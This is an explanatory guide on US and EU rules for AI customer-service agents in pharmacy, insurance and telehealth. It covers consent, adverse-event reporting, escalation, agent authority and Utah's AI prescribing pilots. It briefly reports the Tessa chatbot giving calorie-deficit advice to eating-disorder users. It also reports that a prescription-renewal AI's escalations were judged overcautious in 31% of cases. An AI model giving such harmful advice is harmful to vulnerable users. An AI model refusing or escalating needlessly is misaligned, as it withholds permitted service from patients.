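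The simplest control is to separate reminders from marketing. The agent that sends refill reminders has no access to offers, and another system sends marketing only to people with the required permissions on file.

### Selling Medicare plans by phone

Medicare is stricter about sales calls than the TCPA. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, bars insurers and brokers from making unsolicited calls to sell Medicare Advantage or drug plans, even if a licensed person dials the number. The rules for 2026 plans are the starting point for an agent in the current season:

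- **Permission to contact.** The person must ask for the call or agree to it. The permission covers only the subject she agreed to, and generally lasts 12 months. Unsolicited texts and voicemails are also banned.
- **Scope of appointment.** Before a personal sales appointment, she must agree which types of product to discuss, normally at least 48 hours ahead. The wait doesn't apply to walk-in visits or in the last four days of an enrolment period, which this year are 4 to 7 December. Brokers generally treat unscheduled incoming calls as exempt too.
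- **Disclaimer.** A broker that doesn't offer every plan in the area must say so within the first minute of a sales call. It must give the number of insurers and plans it does offer, and tell the caller where to get information on all her options.
- **Recording.** The broker must record sales, marketing and enrolment calls in full and keep them for ten years.

In November 2025, CMS proposed relaxing several of these rules for 2027 plans. The proposal would remove the 48-hour wait but keep the requirement to agree the scope. Brokers could give the disclaimer later, as long as they did so before discussing benefits, and the disclaimer would no longer mention state health insurance counselling programmes. The proposal would also cut the storage period for recordings to six years.

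The proposal doesn't change the rules by itself, so a broker has to check the text CMS adopted before loosening its AI agent's controls. Keeping the longer wait, earlier disclaimer and ten-year storage would comply with either version of those requirements. But the agent has to read whichever disclaimer wording CMS currently prescribes.

A broker's AI agent can break these rules before a licensed person joins the call. If a caller who agreed to discuss drug plans asks about dental coverage under Medicare Advantage, the agent should record her agreement to the wider scope before transferring her to someone who can discuss it. The agent can't use the call to introduce life insurance. If its conversation with her counts as part of a sales call, the recording has to start when the agent answers, not when it transfers her.

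CMS also restricts sharing of the details the agent collects. A marketing company needs a person's prior written consent, given separately for each recipient, before it shares their data with another Medicare marketing company. The FCC adopted a similar rule requiring separate consent for each seller making automated marketing calls. A court struck it down in January 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) addressed its formal removal that August. A web form that lists many sellers might therefore satisfy the TCPA but not the Medicare rule.

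### What the agent may claim about a drug

A manufacturer may promote a prescription drug only for its approved uses. Novo Nordisk has approval to sell Ozempic for adults with type 2 diabetes and Wegovy, which contains the same active ingredient, for weight loss. If a customer asks the company's agent whether Ozempic would help her lose weight, the agent can tell her what Ozempic is approved for and refer her to her doctor. It can't encourage her to use Ozempic for weight loss, although her doctor may lawfully prescribe it for that.

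Promotional claims must also be truthful and present risks fairly alongside benefits. An agent that answers "How well does it work?" with accurate trial results but doesn't mention the risks fails to meet this requirement. The FDA also requires manufacturers to submit promotional material when they first use it, which is hard when an agent writes something new for each customer. The cautious solution is to have the agent deliver approved passages, each with its risk information attached, and send other product questions to the manufacturer's medical information staff.

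A telehealth company that sells compounded semaglutide has a different problem, because the product has no approved label. In September 2025 the FDA sent Hims & Hers a warning letter about claims on its website, including that its compounded product had the "same active ingredient" as Ozempic and Wegovy. The FDA said these claims implied that the product was the same as an approved drug. The letter is an allegation that no court has ruled on, but it shows that an accurate statement about ingredients can still draw an enforcement action.

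An agent could easily repeat that claim. When a customer asks "Is this the same as Ozempic?", a language model tends to give a brief, friendly answer such as "It has the same active ingredient." A safer answer is "No. This is a compounded drug. The FDA hasn't approved it or checked its safety, effectiveness or quality."

The FTC can also act against sellers that make health claims without sound scientific evidence. In July 2025 the telehealth company NextMed agreed to pay $150,000 to settle FTC charges that included making unsupported weight-loss claims. A company's agent therefore shouldn't predict how much weight a customer will lose, or present one customer's testimonial as a typical result.

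### How debt collectors are limited

Debt collection law is a useful comparison because it translates a ban on harassment into numerical limits that software can check. Under Regulation F, in force since November 2021, a collector is presumed to break the law if it phones someone more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt, or within seven days of speaking to them about that debt. These limits cover outside collectors, such as an agency pursuing a hospital bill, but generally not a hospital collecting its own bills.

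In its first communication, the collector must also say that it is trying to collect a debt and will use any information it obtains for that purpose. In later communications, it must disclose that it is a debt collector. But a collector generally can't reveal the debt to anyone except the person who owes it, her spouse and a few others. The agent therefore has to establish who has answered before it makes these disclosures, though it can safely say in the greeting that it is an AI.

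The TCPA applies to debt collection calls that use an AI voice, even when they stay within the seven-call limit. Without consent, the agent can make only three of these calls to a home landline in 30 days, and none to a mobile phone except in an emergency.

Opt-outs also work differently. A debtor can end nearly all contact by asking in writing, and can also tell a collector to stop using a particular channel, such as the phone. Citing the requirement for a written request, one debt collection trade group asked the FCC to let callers accept opt-outs only through another regulator's method. In its draft, the FCC rejected the idea because it didn't have enough evidence that such methods would protect consumers. If someone tells a collection agent "stop calling me", the agent should stop the calls without requiring a letter.

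## What the agent must notice and pass to a person

A company may have to act on a customer's remark even if it isn't a request like "stop calling me." The semaglutide customer wanted to change a delivery address and mentioned the double dose and the vomiting only in passing. If she had been writing to the drug's manufacturer, that mention could have triggered a legal deadline.

| What the customer reveals | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline |
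|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a drug | The company that holds the drug's approval, and others named on the label | An event that is both serious and unexpected | 15 calendar days to tell the FDA |
| Harm from a device | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers and importers, also some malfunctions | Usually 30 calendar days for manufacturers, 10 working days for facilities |
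| A faulty drug | The manufacturer | Any spoken or written complaint about quality | None in general, but 3 working days to tell the FDA about some defects |
| A grievance | A Medicare plan | Dissatisfaction with the plan or its providers | 30 days to answer, or 24 hours in a few cases |
| An appeal | A Medicare plan | A challenge to a refusal to cover or pay | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 7 to 60 days |
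| An emergency | Anyone who owes the customer a duty of care | Signs of immediate danger | At once |

### Adverse events

The current rule for approved drugs, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, counts both harm from overdoses and a drug's failure to work as adverse events. A customer who says "three months and it's done nothing" is therefore reporting an adverse event.

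The company that holds the drug's approval has the duty to report. Any other company named on the label as manufacturer, packer or distributor must either report serious, unexpected events itself or pass all serious events to the approval holder within five calendar days. A pharmacy that only dispenses the drug has no duty under this rule. Its staff can report voluntarily through MedWatch, the FDA's public reporting system, and HIPAA lets them do so without the patient's authorisation. Large compounders registered with the FDA as outsourcing facilities must also report, but federal law doesn't require ordinary compounding pharmacies to. An agent for a telehealth seller that uses an ordinary compounding pharmacy could be told about many events that nobody has a federal duty to report.

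FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), non-binding guidance based on an international standard, lists the minimum contents of a report:

- an adverse event, or another reportable observation such as a medication error;
- a suspect drug;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter, meaning the person who supplied the facts.

"Identifiable" means only that there is evidence of a real person. A patient's age, sex or initials are enough, but a username is not. If one of the four is missing, the company should try to get it, which is easiest while the customer is still in the chat.

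An event is serious if it involves death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if, based on medical judgment, it may need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the label doesn't list it or lists only a milder or less specific form. The semaglutide customer is at home and the label lists vomiting, so the manufacturer would probably include her case in a periodic report, which is due quarterly for a drug's first three years and then annually. If a hospital admitted her with a condition the label doesn't mention, the 15-day deadline would apply.

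The agent should not judge whether an adverse event is unexpected. That depends on whether the drug's official product information already lists the event, and *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which general-purpose models had difficulty identifying listed events. The agent should collect the facts and keep the customer's own words. FDA warns against inference, so a summary that turns "I can't keep water down" into "mild nausea" makes the report inaccurate.

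The deadline can start before any employee knows about the event. On a chat service or app that a manufacturer runs, or that a vendor runs for it, the deadline under the guidance runs from the moment the customer posts enough information for a report. If staff find a serious, unexpected event in a transcript 20 days later, the report is five days late. For phone calls, the deadline probably also runs from the call, because the regulation sets the start at the company's "initial receipt of the information". A manufacturer might argue that no "personnel" had the information until a person read the transcript, but that argument looks weak given the regulation's wording.

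### Faulty products

"The pen didn't click" and "these tablets are a different colour" are product complaints. Federal manufacturing rules require drug makers to have written procedures for handling them, and an archived FDA inspection guide instructs inspectors to check that those procedures also identify serious, unexpected adverse events.

Some defects have a shorter reporting deadline than injuries do, so a company may have to tell the FDA about a cloudy vial sooner than about a hospital admission. eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* requires approval holders to file a "field alert report" within three working days of learning about problems such as contamination, significant deterioration, or labelling that could cause a mix-up. The agent should ask for the lot number and tell the customer to keep the product.

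A pharmacy's agent has a more pressing reason to pass on the remark about the tablets. The pharmacy may have switched to another manufacturer's version or dispensed the wrong drug, and a pharmacist needs to find out which before the customer takes another tablet.

### Grievances and appeals

CMS's *Grievances* defines a member's complaint about her Medicare plan or one of its doctors as a grievance, even if she doesn't ask for a remedy. Complaints about coverage decisions are the exception because they go through a separate appeals process. Suppose a member tells her plan's agent, "I waited an hour yesterday and then your man was rude to me. Anyway, what's my copay?" If the agent answers the copay question and closes the conversation, it has probably missed a grievance.

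Members can file grievances orally, within 60 days of the event. The plan has 30 days to answer and can sometimes take 14 more. It has only 24 hours if the member is complaining that the plan refused to expedite a coverage decision or appeal, or that it extended its deadline for one. For drug plans, CMS applies the 24-hour limit to refusals to expedite.

An appeal challenges the plan's refusal to cover or pay for something. CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances* gives a member 65 days from the date of the refusal notice to file one. "You turned down my Ozempic and I need it" belongs in the appeals process. If the agent logs it as a grievance, the member may get an apology within 30 days while her time to appeal runs out. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the plan to decide promptly which process applies and to tell the member. A memo from HHS (2019) allows the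 plan to tell her verbally during the call, so an agent can say "I've recorded that as an appeal" if the plan is confident in the agent's classification. The plan must also record when it received each grievance, how it resolved it and when it told the member.

CMS updated its guidance on all of this in July 2026, according to its *Medicare Prescription Drug Appeals & Grievances*, so plans need to check any categories they programmed into their agents before then.

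### Emergencies

Few laws specify how a customer service agent must handle an emergency. New York and California require operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, but both laws exclude bots used only for customer service. A pharmacy or clinic faces more risk from an ordinary negligence claim than from these laws. If it invites patients to send messages at any hour, a court could well expect it to take reasonable care in handling those messages.

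No statute defines the danger signs, so clinicians have to write the list. Chest pain, trouble breathing and a stated plan to die should interrupt whatever the agent is doing, even halfway through an address change. The agent then gives a fixed instruction that clinicians have approved and starts the transfer. For suicidal thoughts, that instruction would normally include 988, the national crisis line, which people can call or text at any time.

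### Remarks that could mean several things

Customers rarely use the terms used in the regulations. A customer who says "The new pills don't agree with me" is probably reporting an adverse event, but she hasn't said what happened. The agent should ask "What happens when you take them?" and record her answer word for word. If she replies that her throat swells, this is an emergency.

A customer who says "I can't afford to keep taking it" hasn't reported an adverse event, because she describes no harm. If she has already stopped taking the drug and feels ill, that may be one, because the US definition includes withdrawal. To a Medicare drug plan, the same words could be a grievance about cost or the start of a request for a lower copay, which the plan must treat as a coverage decision. If the drug is insulin or an epilepsy medicine, stopping suddenly can be dangerous. The agent should therefore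 ask whether she has missed any doses before it sends a link to a discount programme, which is how many companies would have it reply.

A customer who says "you people are killing me" is usually angry about the service, and a Medicare plan probably already has to treat that as a grievance. But she may mean that the drug is making her seriously ill, or she may be in despair. A keyword filter for "killing" would send a suicide hotline number to someone who is only angry about the service, and would miss "I won't be needing any more refills", which could be a sign of suicidal intent. The agent can ask, "I'm sorry. Are you unwell, or have we done something wrong?" and act on the answer. If she doesn't answer, the agent should pass her to a person.

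### What it costs to miss fewer cases

Suppose a manufacturer's agent receives 100,000 messages, and 500 of them (0.5%) mention an adverse event. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds 475 events, misses 25 and raises 4,975 false alarms. Staff must read 5,450 flagged messages, about one in eleven of which mentions an event.

Most detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a message goes to staff. The table compares that threshold with a stricter and a looser one, using invented but plausible error rates and assuming each review takes three minutes.

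| Threshold | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 400 | 100 | 995 | 70 |
| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 475 | 25 | 4,975 | 273 |
| Loose: catches 99%, wrongly flags 20% | 495 | 5 | 19,900 | 1,020 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds 75 more events and takes about 2.7 more staff hours for each. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one finds only 20 more, at about 37 hours each. Spending that long may still be worthwhile to find a patient with a failing liver, but probably not to find another case of mild nausea, so a company might set a looser threshold for danger signs than for side effects in general.

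There are so many false alarms because adverse events are rare. If 5% of messages contained one, about half the alarms at the same middle setting would be correct. A company can get closer to that rate by using separate detectors for side-effect conversations and parking questions, but it would then miss more of the events that customers mention while asking about parking.

The 25 missed events don't appear in any queue. The company will learn about them only if staff also read a random sample of the messages that the detector did not flag.

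### How well models do on real messages

The 95% in that example is a high estimate. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Physicians who couldn't see the tools' answers judged that 165 of the messages described a hazard, such as a worsening mental health problem or a child's overdose. Although the language models were instructed to escalate when in doubt, GPT-5.5 caught only 53 of the 165 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3.

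No tool or combination of tools met the researchers' standard for working without a physician, which was to catch 80% of hazards and correctly clear 80% of harmless messages. The best screen for use with human review was a simple statistical model based on the words in each message. It caught 85.5% of hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 73% of hazards, so the screen saved the clinicians very little work.

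The same models did far better on invented cases. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 similar labelled examples to consult, both caught all 27 hazards in 41 scenarios written by physicians. With the same help on the real messages, GPT-5.5 caught 43 of the 165 and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36. The real messages used simpler and more colloquial language.

These results may not apply directly to a customer service agent. AI companies have since released stronger models, and the study's tools received one message at a time and could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers also removed purely administrative messages, so hazards would be rarer in an ordinary service inbox and a larger share of flagged messages would be false alarms. Every method did badly even though the physicians largely agreed with one another, and the messages may have contained too little information for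 any tool to learn the physicians' standard.

The evidence from India is more encouraging. Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly from families with a pregnancy or a new baby. Its first triage system gave a language model a list of danger signs and asked it whether each message was an emergency. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. A model now translates the message and picks out symptoms from a list of 184, then ordinary code applies rules that clinicians wrote. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

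On 427 test messages containing 147 emergencies, the share of emergencies caught rose from 56.5% to 81%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the clinicians' rules, since a model given those rules in its instructions caught 83.7%. Separating the steps made mistakes easier to trace. For example, the system missed a pregnant woman's dangerously high blood pressure because the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk. A clinician could correct the rule without changing the model.

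Noora Health began using the new system in June 2026. It has since sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as unnecessary, whereas 38% of flags were wrong in the test. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that busy nurses may not correct every mistake, which may partly explain the lower live figure. The system also missed 28 of the 147 emergencies in the test. It does not communicate with patients, and nurses and doctors make the final decision.

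Rare cases cause the same problem in finding adverse events. In 2021, Magge and colleagues tested a system on tweets about drugs, about 7% of which mentioned an adverse event. The system, which is older than today's language models, scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 means finding every event with no false alarms.

A drug maker preparing a patient-facing agent has tried to plan for all of these situations. Guidehouse's *Operationalizing governance for a patient-facing AI system*, a consultancy's account of its own work, describes separate escalation routes for medication safety events and crises, 43 test scenarios, and 167 complex prompts that combined several risks. It doesn't report what share of the tests the agent handled correctly. Given Basu's results, a company should also want its agent's score on messages real patients wrote.

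### Tessa and the helpline that closed

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American non-profit, decided to close the helpline that its staff and volunteers had run for more than 20 years. The staff had recently voted to unionise. The association planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot that researchers had designed to help prevent eating disorders. An earlier version had reduced concerns about weight and shape in a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk of eating disorders.

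At the end of May, days before the helpline was due to close, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and published its advice, which included a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, weekly weighing and measuring body fat with callipers. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa offline within a day or so.

The trial tested a chatbot with scripted replies. Cass, which operated Tessa, said it later added generative AI features, and the association said it had not approved the change. The trial therefore provided no evidence about the replies Maxwell received. The closure made the failure more serious because an eating-disorder service needs trained people to take over when a conversation becomes risky, and the association was about to lose its own trained staff.

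### Handing the conversation over

A safe hand-off lets the person taking over act without making the customer explain the problem again. If the semaglutide customer wrote to her pharmacy in the evening, the agent's note to the pharmacist might look like this.

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Urgency | High: symptoms now, next dose due tonight |
| Her own words | "I doubled last week's dose and I've been vomiting" |
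| From her record | Weekly semaglutide injection, with the prescribed dose |
| Identity | Confirmed by one-time code |
| Already told her | Poison centre number; no advice about the dose |
| Still unknown | Amount injected; whether she can keep fluids down |
| How to reach her | Confirmed phone number and current location |
| Also open | Possible adverse event; address not yet changed |

The "still unknown" line stops the pharmacist from assuming that missing information means there is no problem. A model's fluent summary may leave out what nobody asked or state a guess as fact, so the note should link to the full conversation.

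The agent may need to pass the customer's case to more than one person. The pharmacist needs this note immediately, while whoever handles adverse events can have a copy the next morning. The agent shouldn't keep her in the chat to collect a lot number before transferring her.

The agent should transfer the customer live when waiting could do harm. It should stay with the customer until a person accepts the conversation, because the software shows a transfer as successful even if it goes to an unanswered queue. A callback is enough for most grievances and mild side effects. The agent should confirm the number, promise a time that staff can meet, and create a task with a named owner. If the customer doesn't pick up, the task should stay open until someone has tried again.

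The company has to decide before launch what happens when nobody is available. If the semaglutide customer writes at two in the morning, the agent can give her the national poison line, 1-800-222-1222, which specialists answer around the clock, and alert an on-call pharmacist. It should say plainly that no pharmacist is there yet, because "Someone will be with you shortly" could persuade her to wait when she should be calling for help. A company that can't arrange night cover should at least say so before customers describe their symptoms.

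If a customer is in immediate danger and can't call 911, the company may have to call for her. A 911 call from a call centre normally reaches dispatchers near the centre, who may be in a different state from the customer, so staff need a way to reach the emergency service where she is. HIPAA allows a covered entity to share information that it believes in good faith is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Because this requires a judgment about the customer's danger, the agent should alert an employee who can make that judgment and place the call.

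## Which actions the agent may complete by itself

After the pharmacist has dealt with the double dose, the semaglutide customer still wants her delivery address changed. The agent could do that in a second and, with access to the right software, could release the refill, raise the dose or cancel the subscription just as fast. For each action, the company has to decide how much of it the agent may complete without a person. There are five levels of authority.

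| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Reads a record and reports what it holds | "Your parcel left on Tuesday" |
| Recommend | Proposes an action that someone else may take or ignore | Suggests to the pharmacist that the refill should wait |
| Draft | Prepares the whole action, which takes effect only if an authorised person approves it | Fills in a renewal for the prescriber to sign |
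| Submit after the customer confirms | Reads back the details and carries out the action once the customer agrees | Changes the delivery address |
| Decide | Chooses the outcome and carries it out, with nobody approving that case | Renews a prescription |

The levels measure how much of an action the agent completes, not how much harm it can do. An agent that only recommends a dose to a customer may be practising medicine without a licence, while one that submits an address change itself is doing clerical work.

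### Whose permission each action needs

An action may need the customer's consent, a professional's judgement and the company's approval, and none of these can replace another. The company can give its agent less authority than the law allows, for instance by capping refunds, but not more.

| Action | Customer's consent | Professional's judgement | Highest usual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill status | Proof of identity only | None | Look up |
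| Address change | Yes | None, unless the new address is in another state | Submit |
| Refill request | Yes | A pharmacist, before dispensing | Submit |
| Plan enrolment | Yes, from the person enrolling or a legal representative | A licensed agent or broker | Draft |
| Claim denial on medical grounds | Not needed | A clinician | Draft |
| New prescription | Yes | A prescriber | Draft |
| Cancellation | Yes | None | Submit |

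If the prescriber has already authorised further refills, the agent can submit a customer's refill request, but the pharmacist still has to check the prescription before dispensing. If no refills remain, the customer needs a renewal, which is a new decision by a prescriber, so the agent can only prepare the request. The semaglutide customer will run out early because she doubled a dose, and a pharmacist should know that before sending more.

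The agent can record a customer's new address by itself, but if the address is in another state, the next shipment should wait until someone has checked the licences. The pharmacy generally needs a licence to ship into that state, and if the customer has moved there, her telehealth clinician may need one too.

Before submitting an enrolment application, brokers on the federal insurance marketplace must document that the customer reviewed it and confirmed its accuracy. In early 2024, regulators received tens of thousands of complaints about brokers who enrolled people or switched their plans without consent. An AI agent should read back the plan's name, premium and start date before asking the customer to confirm, because a yes to "Shall I go ahead?" after a long conversation is a weak confirmation.

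The agent may cancel a subscription by itself, because cancellation needs only the customer's decision. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's more detailed "click to cancel" rule in July 2025, but the act still applies. If a customer cancels a subscription for an antidepressant, the agent should tell the clinician, because stopping the drug suddenly can make the customer ill, but it should stop the charges at once rather than wait for the clinician's reply.

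A customer's confirmation can't replace a prescriber's decision. If a customer picks a higher dose from a menu and the agent updates the order, the agent has changed a prescription, even if she clearly confirmed the change. A licensed person's signature may not be enough either. In November 2025 a jury convicted the founder of Done Global, a telehealth company, over its distribution of the stimulant Adderall, although licensed clinicians had signed the prescriptions. Prosecutors described an "auto-refill" feature that generated monthly refill requests for subscribers who chose it, and a pay policy that discouraged follow-up visits.

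### Refusing to pay for care

Health insurers review whether care is medically necessary, often before the patient receives it. This advance review is called prior authorisation. Software may speed up the reviews, and most of the rules let it approve a request by itself and restrict only refusals.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The AI must consider the patient's own clinical history and may not rely solely on group data. The ban on delay could affect an AI customer service agent that keeps asking a health plan member for more documents.

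Medicare Advantage plans work under general rules that predate today's agents. In a February 2024 memo, CMS confirmed that plans may use algorithms to help with coverage decisions. In the memo's example, software predicts how long a patient will need nursing care. The plan can't end coverage just because the predicted date has arrived. It must first reassess the patient's condition. CMS proposed a rule specifically on AI later that year but didn't adopt it.

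Four more states had new laws or restrictions by July, according to a law firm's count cited in PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Iowa has expressly permitted AI in prior authorisation since 1 July. Georgia's SB 444 lets AI take part in decisions but requires a human review before any refusal. The bill doesn't require insurers to tell patients that they used AI.

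| Rule | In force | Who must make or review a refusal | What the law requires of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Since January 2025 | A physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Medicare Advantage | Since January 2024 in its present form | A physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field | Review the case before the plan issues the refusal |
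| Texas SB 815 | Since September 2025 | Reviewers working under a physician's direction | AI may not make the refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Since July 2026 | The insurer's medical director | Use independent judgement, and don't rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Georgia SB 444 | From January 2027 | A qualified reviewer, with a clinical peer | AI may not override the clinical peer |

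The Texas wording is the strictest. If an insurer's AI drafts a refusal and a physician later signs it, the refusal could still count as "partly" the AI's decision. Nebraska only forbids using AI as the sole basis for a refusal.

These state laws generally don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer to process claims. Most Americans with health insurance through work are in such plans. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional about a refusal on medical grounds only if the worker appeals. On 16 September 2026, Connecticut announced rules on how insurers may use AI in state employee health plans. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that the state comptroller, Sean Scanlon, wants legislators to enact similar rules for every plan the state regulates.

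A customer service agent can refuse coverage without anyone intending it to. Suppose a member asks "Will you cover Ozempic for me?" and the agent finds a policy document and answers "No, that's only for diabetes." The member may give up, although no clinician has reviewed her case and she has received no notice of her right to appeal. The agent can quote the policy, but it should then offer to submit a formal coverage request.

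### What counts as human review

The laws in the table require a qualified reviewer to act before the refusal goes out and, in most cases, to look at the individual patient. None sets a minimum time for the review or specifies how often a reviewer should be expected to disagree with the software.

Critics argue that reviewers may approve whatever the software proposes. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Software had first flagged claims whose test or treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis. Cigna replied that the process covered low-cost procedures and took place after patients had received the care.

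Managers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted. Those employees reviewed individual cases but had almost no room to depart from the prediction.

Even a careful reviewer may defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. An insurer's physician who sees only a summary written by the AI would probably do no better than these specialists, who were looking at the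 image itself.

The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* opposes even "semiautonomous" AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage. It also calls for insurers to disclose the logic and data behind refusals, and for audits whenever the model or clinical guidelines change significantly. Physicians have a financial interest here, since refusals cost them income, but audits would test the insurers' claim that their reviewers make the decisions. The agreement rate alone can't show whether a reviewer who never disagrees has excellent software or isn't reading the files. An insurer could also add cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

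### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agent that refuses to reimburse surgery makes such a decision, unlike one that reports a parcel's location. The article allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the person gives explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the company can rely only on explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the customer has the right to have a person step in, to give her side and to contest the result.

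A customer's "yes" can therefore authorise an automated decision in Europe, though it doesn't override national laws on who may prescribe.

European regulators' guidance requires a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and warns companies not to fabricate human involvement. The EU's highest court went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. A German agency produced credit scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's scoring of an insurance claim could count as an automated decision even if a human sends the letter.

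The EU AI Act classes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. Before using such a system, insurers will have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers will have to design the system so that these people can override it and stay alert to automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The high-risk category doesn't mention private insurers' claims decisions, so the main protection for those is Article 22 of the GDPR. In the United States, insurers may not charge people more for individual health plans because of their medical history, with or without AI.

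### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah has given AI more authority over patients' treatment than any other state has. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a licensing agency agree to relax a state rule for an individual company, usually for 12 months. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions.

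The patient first proves her identity. The chatbot then confirms the existing prescription through a national pharmacy database and asks about her medical history (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers her to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The programme began with 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI can't start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic also left out injectables, so the semaglutide customer couldn't use it for her weekly injection. The company hopes to add drugs of that type later.

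The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases in which Doctronic gains authority. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. On the five-level scale, Doctronic starts at "draft" and moves to "decide".

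The state has tightened the first step. Doctronic could originally move on after 250 renewals in total, but now needs 250 in each group of medications and approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache medicines. Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and the office may extend a pilot twice, by 12 months each time.

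A second company, Nolla Health, received permission in October 2026 for its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state office describes such pilots somewhat differently, saying that two physicians must approve each early prescription and that the final stage is a monthly audit of at least 10%.

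Nolla's AI can choose only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Fixed rules exclude patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of these exclusions. If a severe adverse event occurs, it must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and physicians must again review every prescription.

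The waivers are narrow. Every prescription still goes out under a named physician's licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to obey every law that the agreement doesn't expressly waive, and it bars the company's terms of service from disclaiming liability for medical harm. A state can't waive the FDA's authority over medical devices. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

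Other pilots cover psychiatric refills and physical therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three pilots approved in October could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

### The results so far

In May, Utah published figures from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

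At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would endorse about 22 of them. If clinicians later checked a random 10% of renewals, they would see about two of those 22, after the patients had received the drugs. Not all 22 would be dangerous, since a physician may have wanted only one more answer from the patient.

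The AI escalated the other 28% of requests. Physicians thought 31% of these escalations were overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would make the service more convenient, but it would also increase wrong approvals unless the company found a way to tell unnecessary escalations from necessary ones. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price of a renewal as $4, which probably doesn't pay for much of a physician's time.

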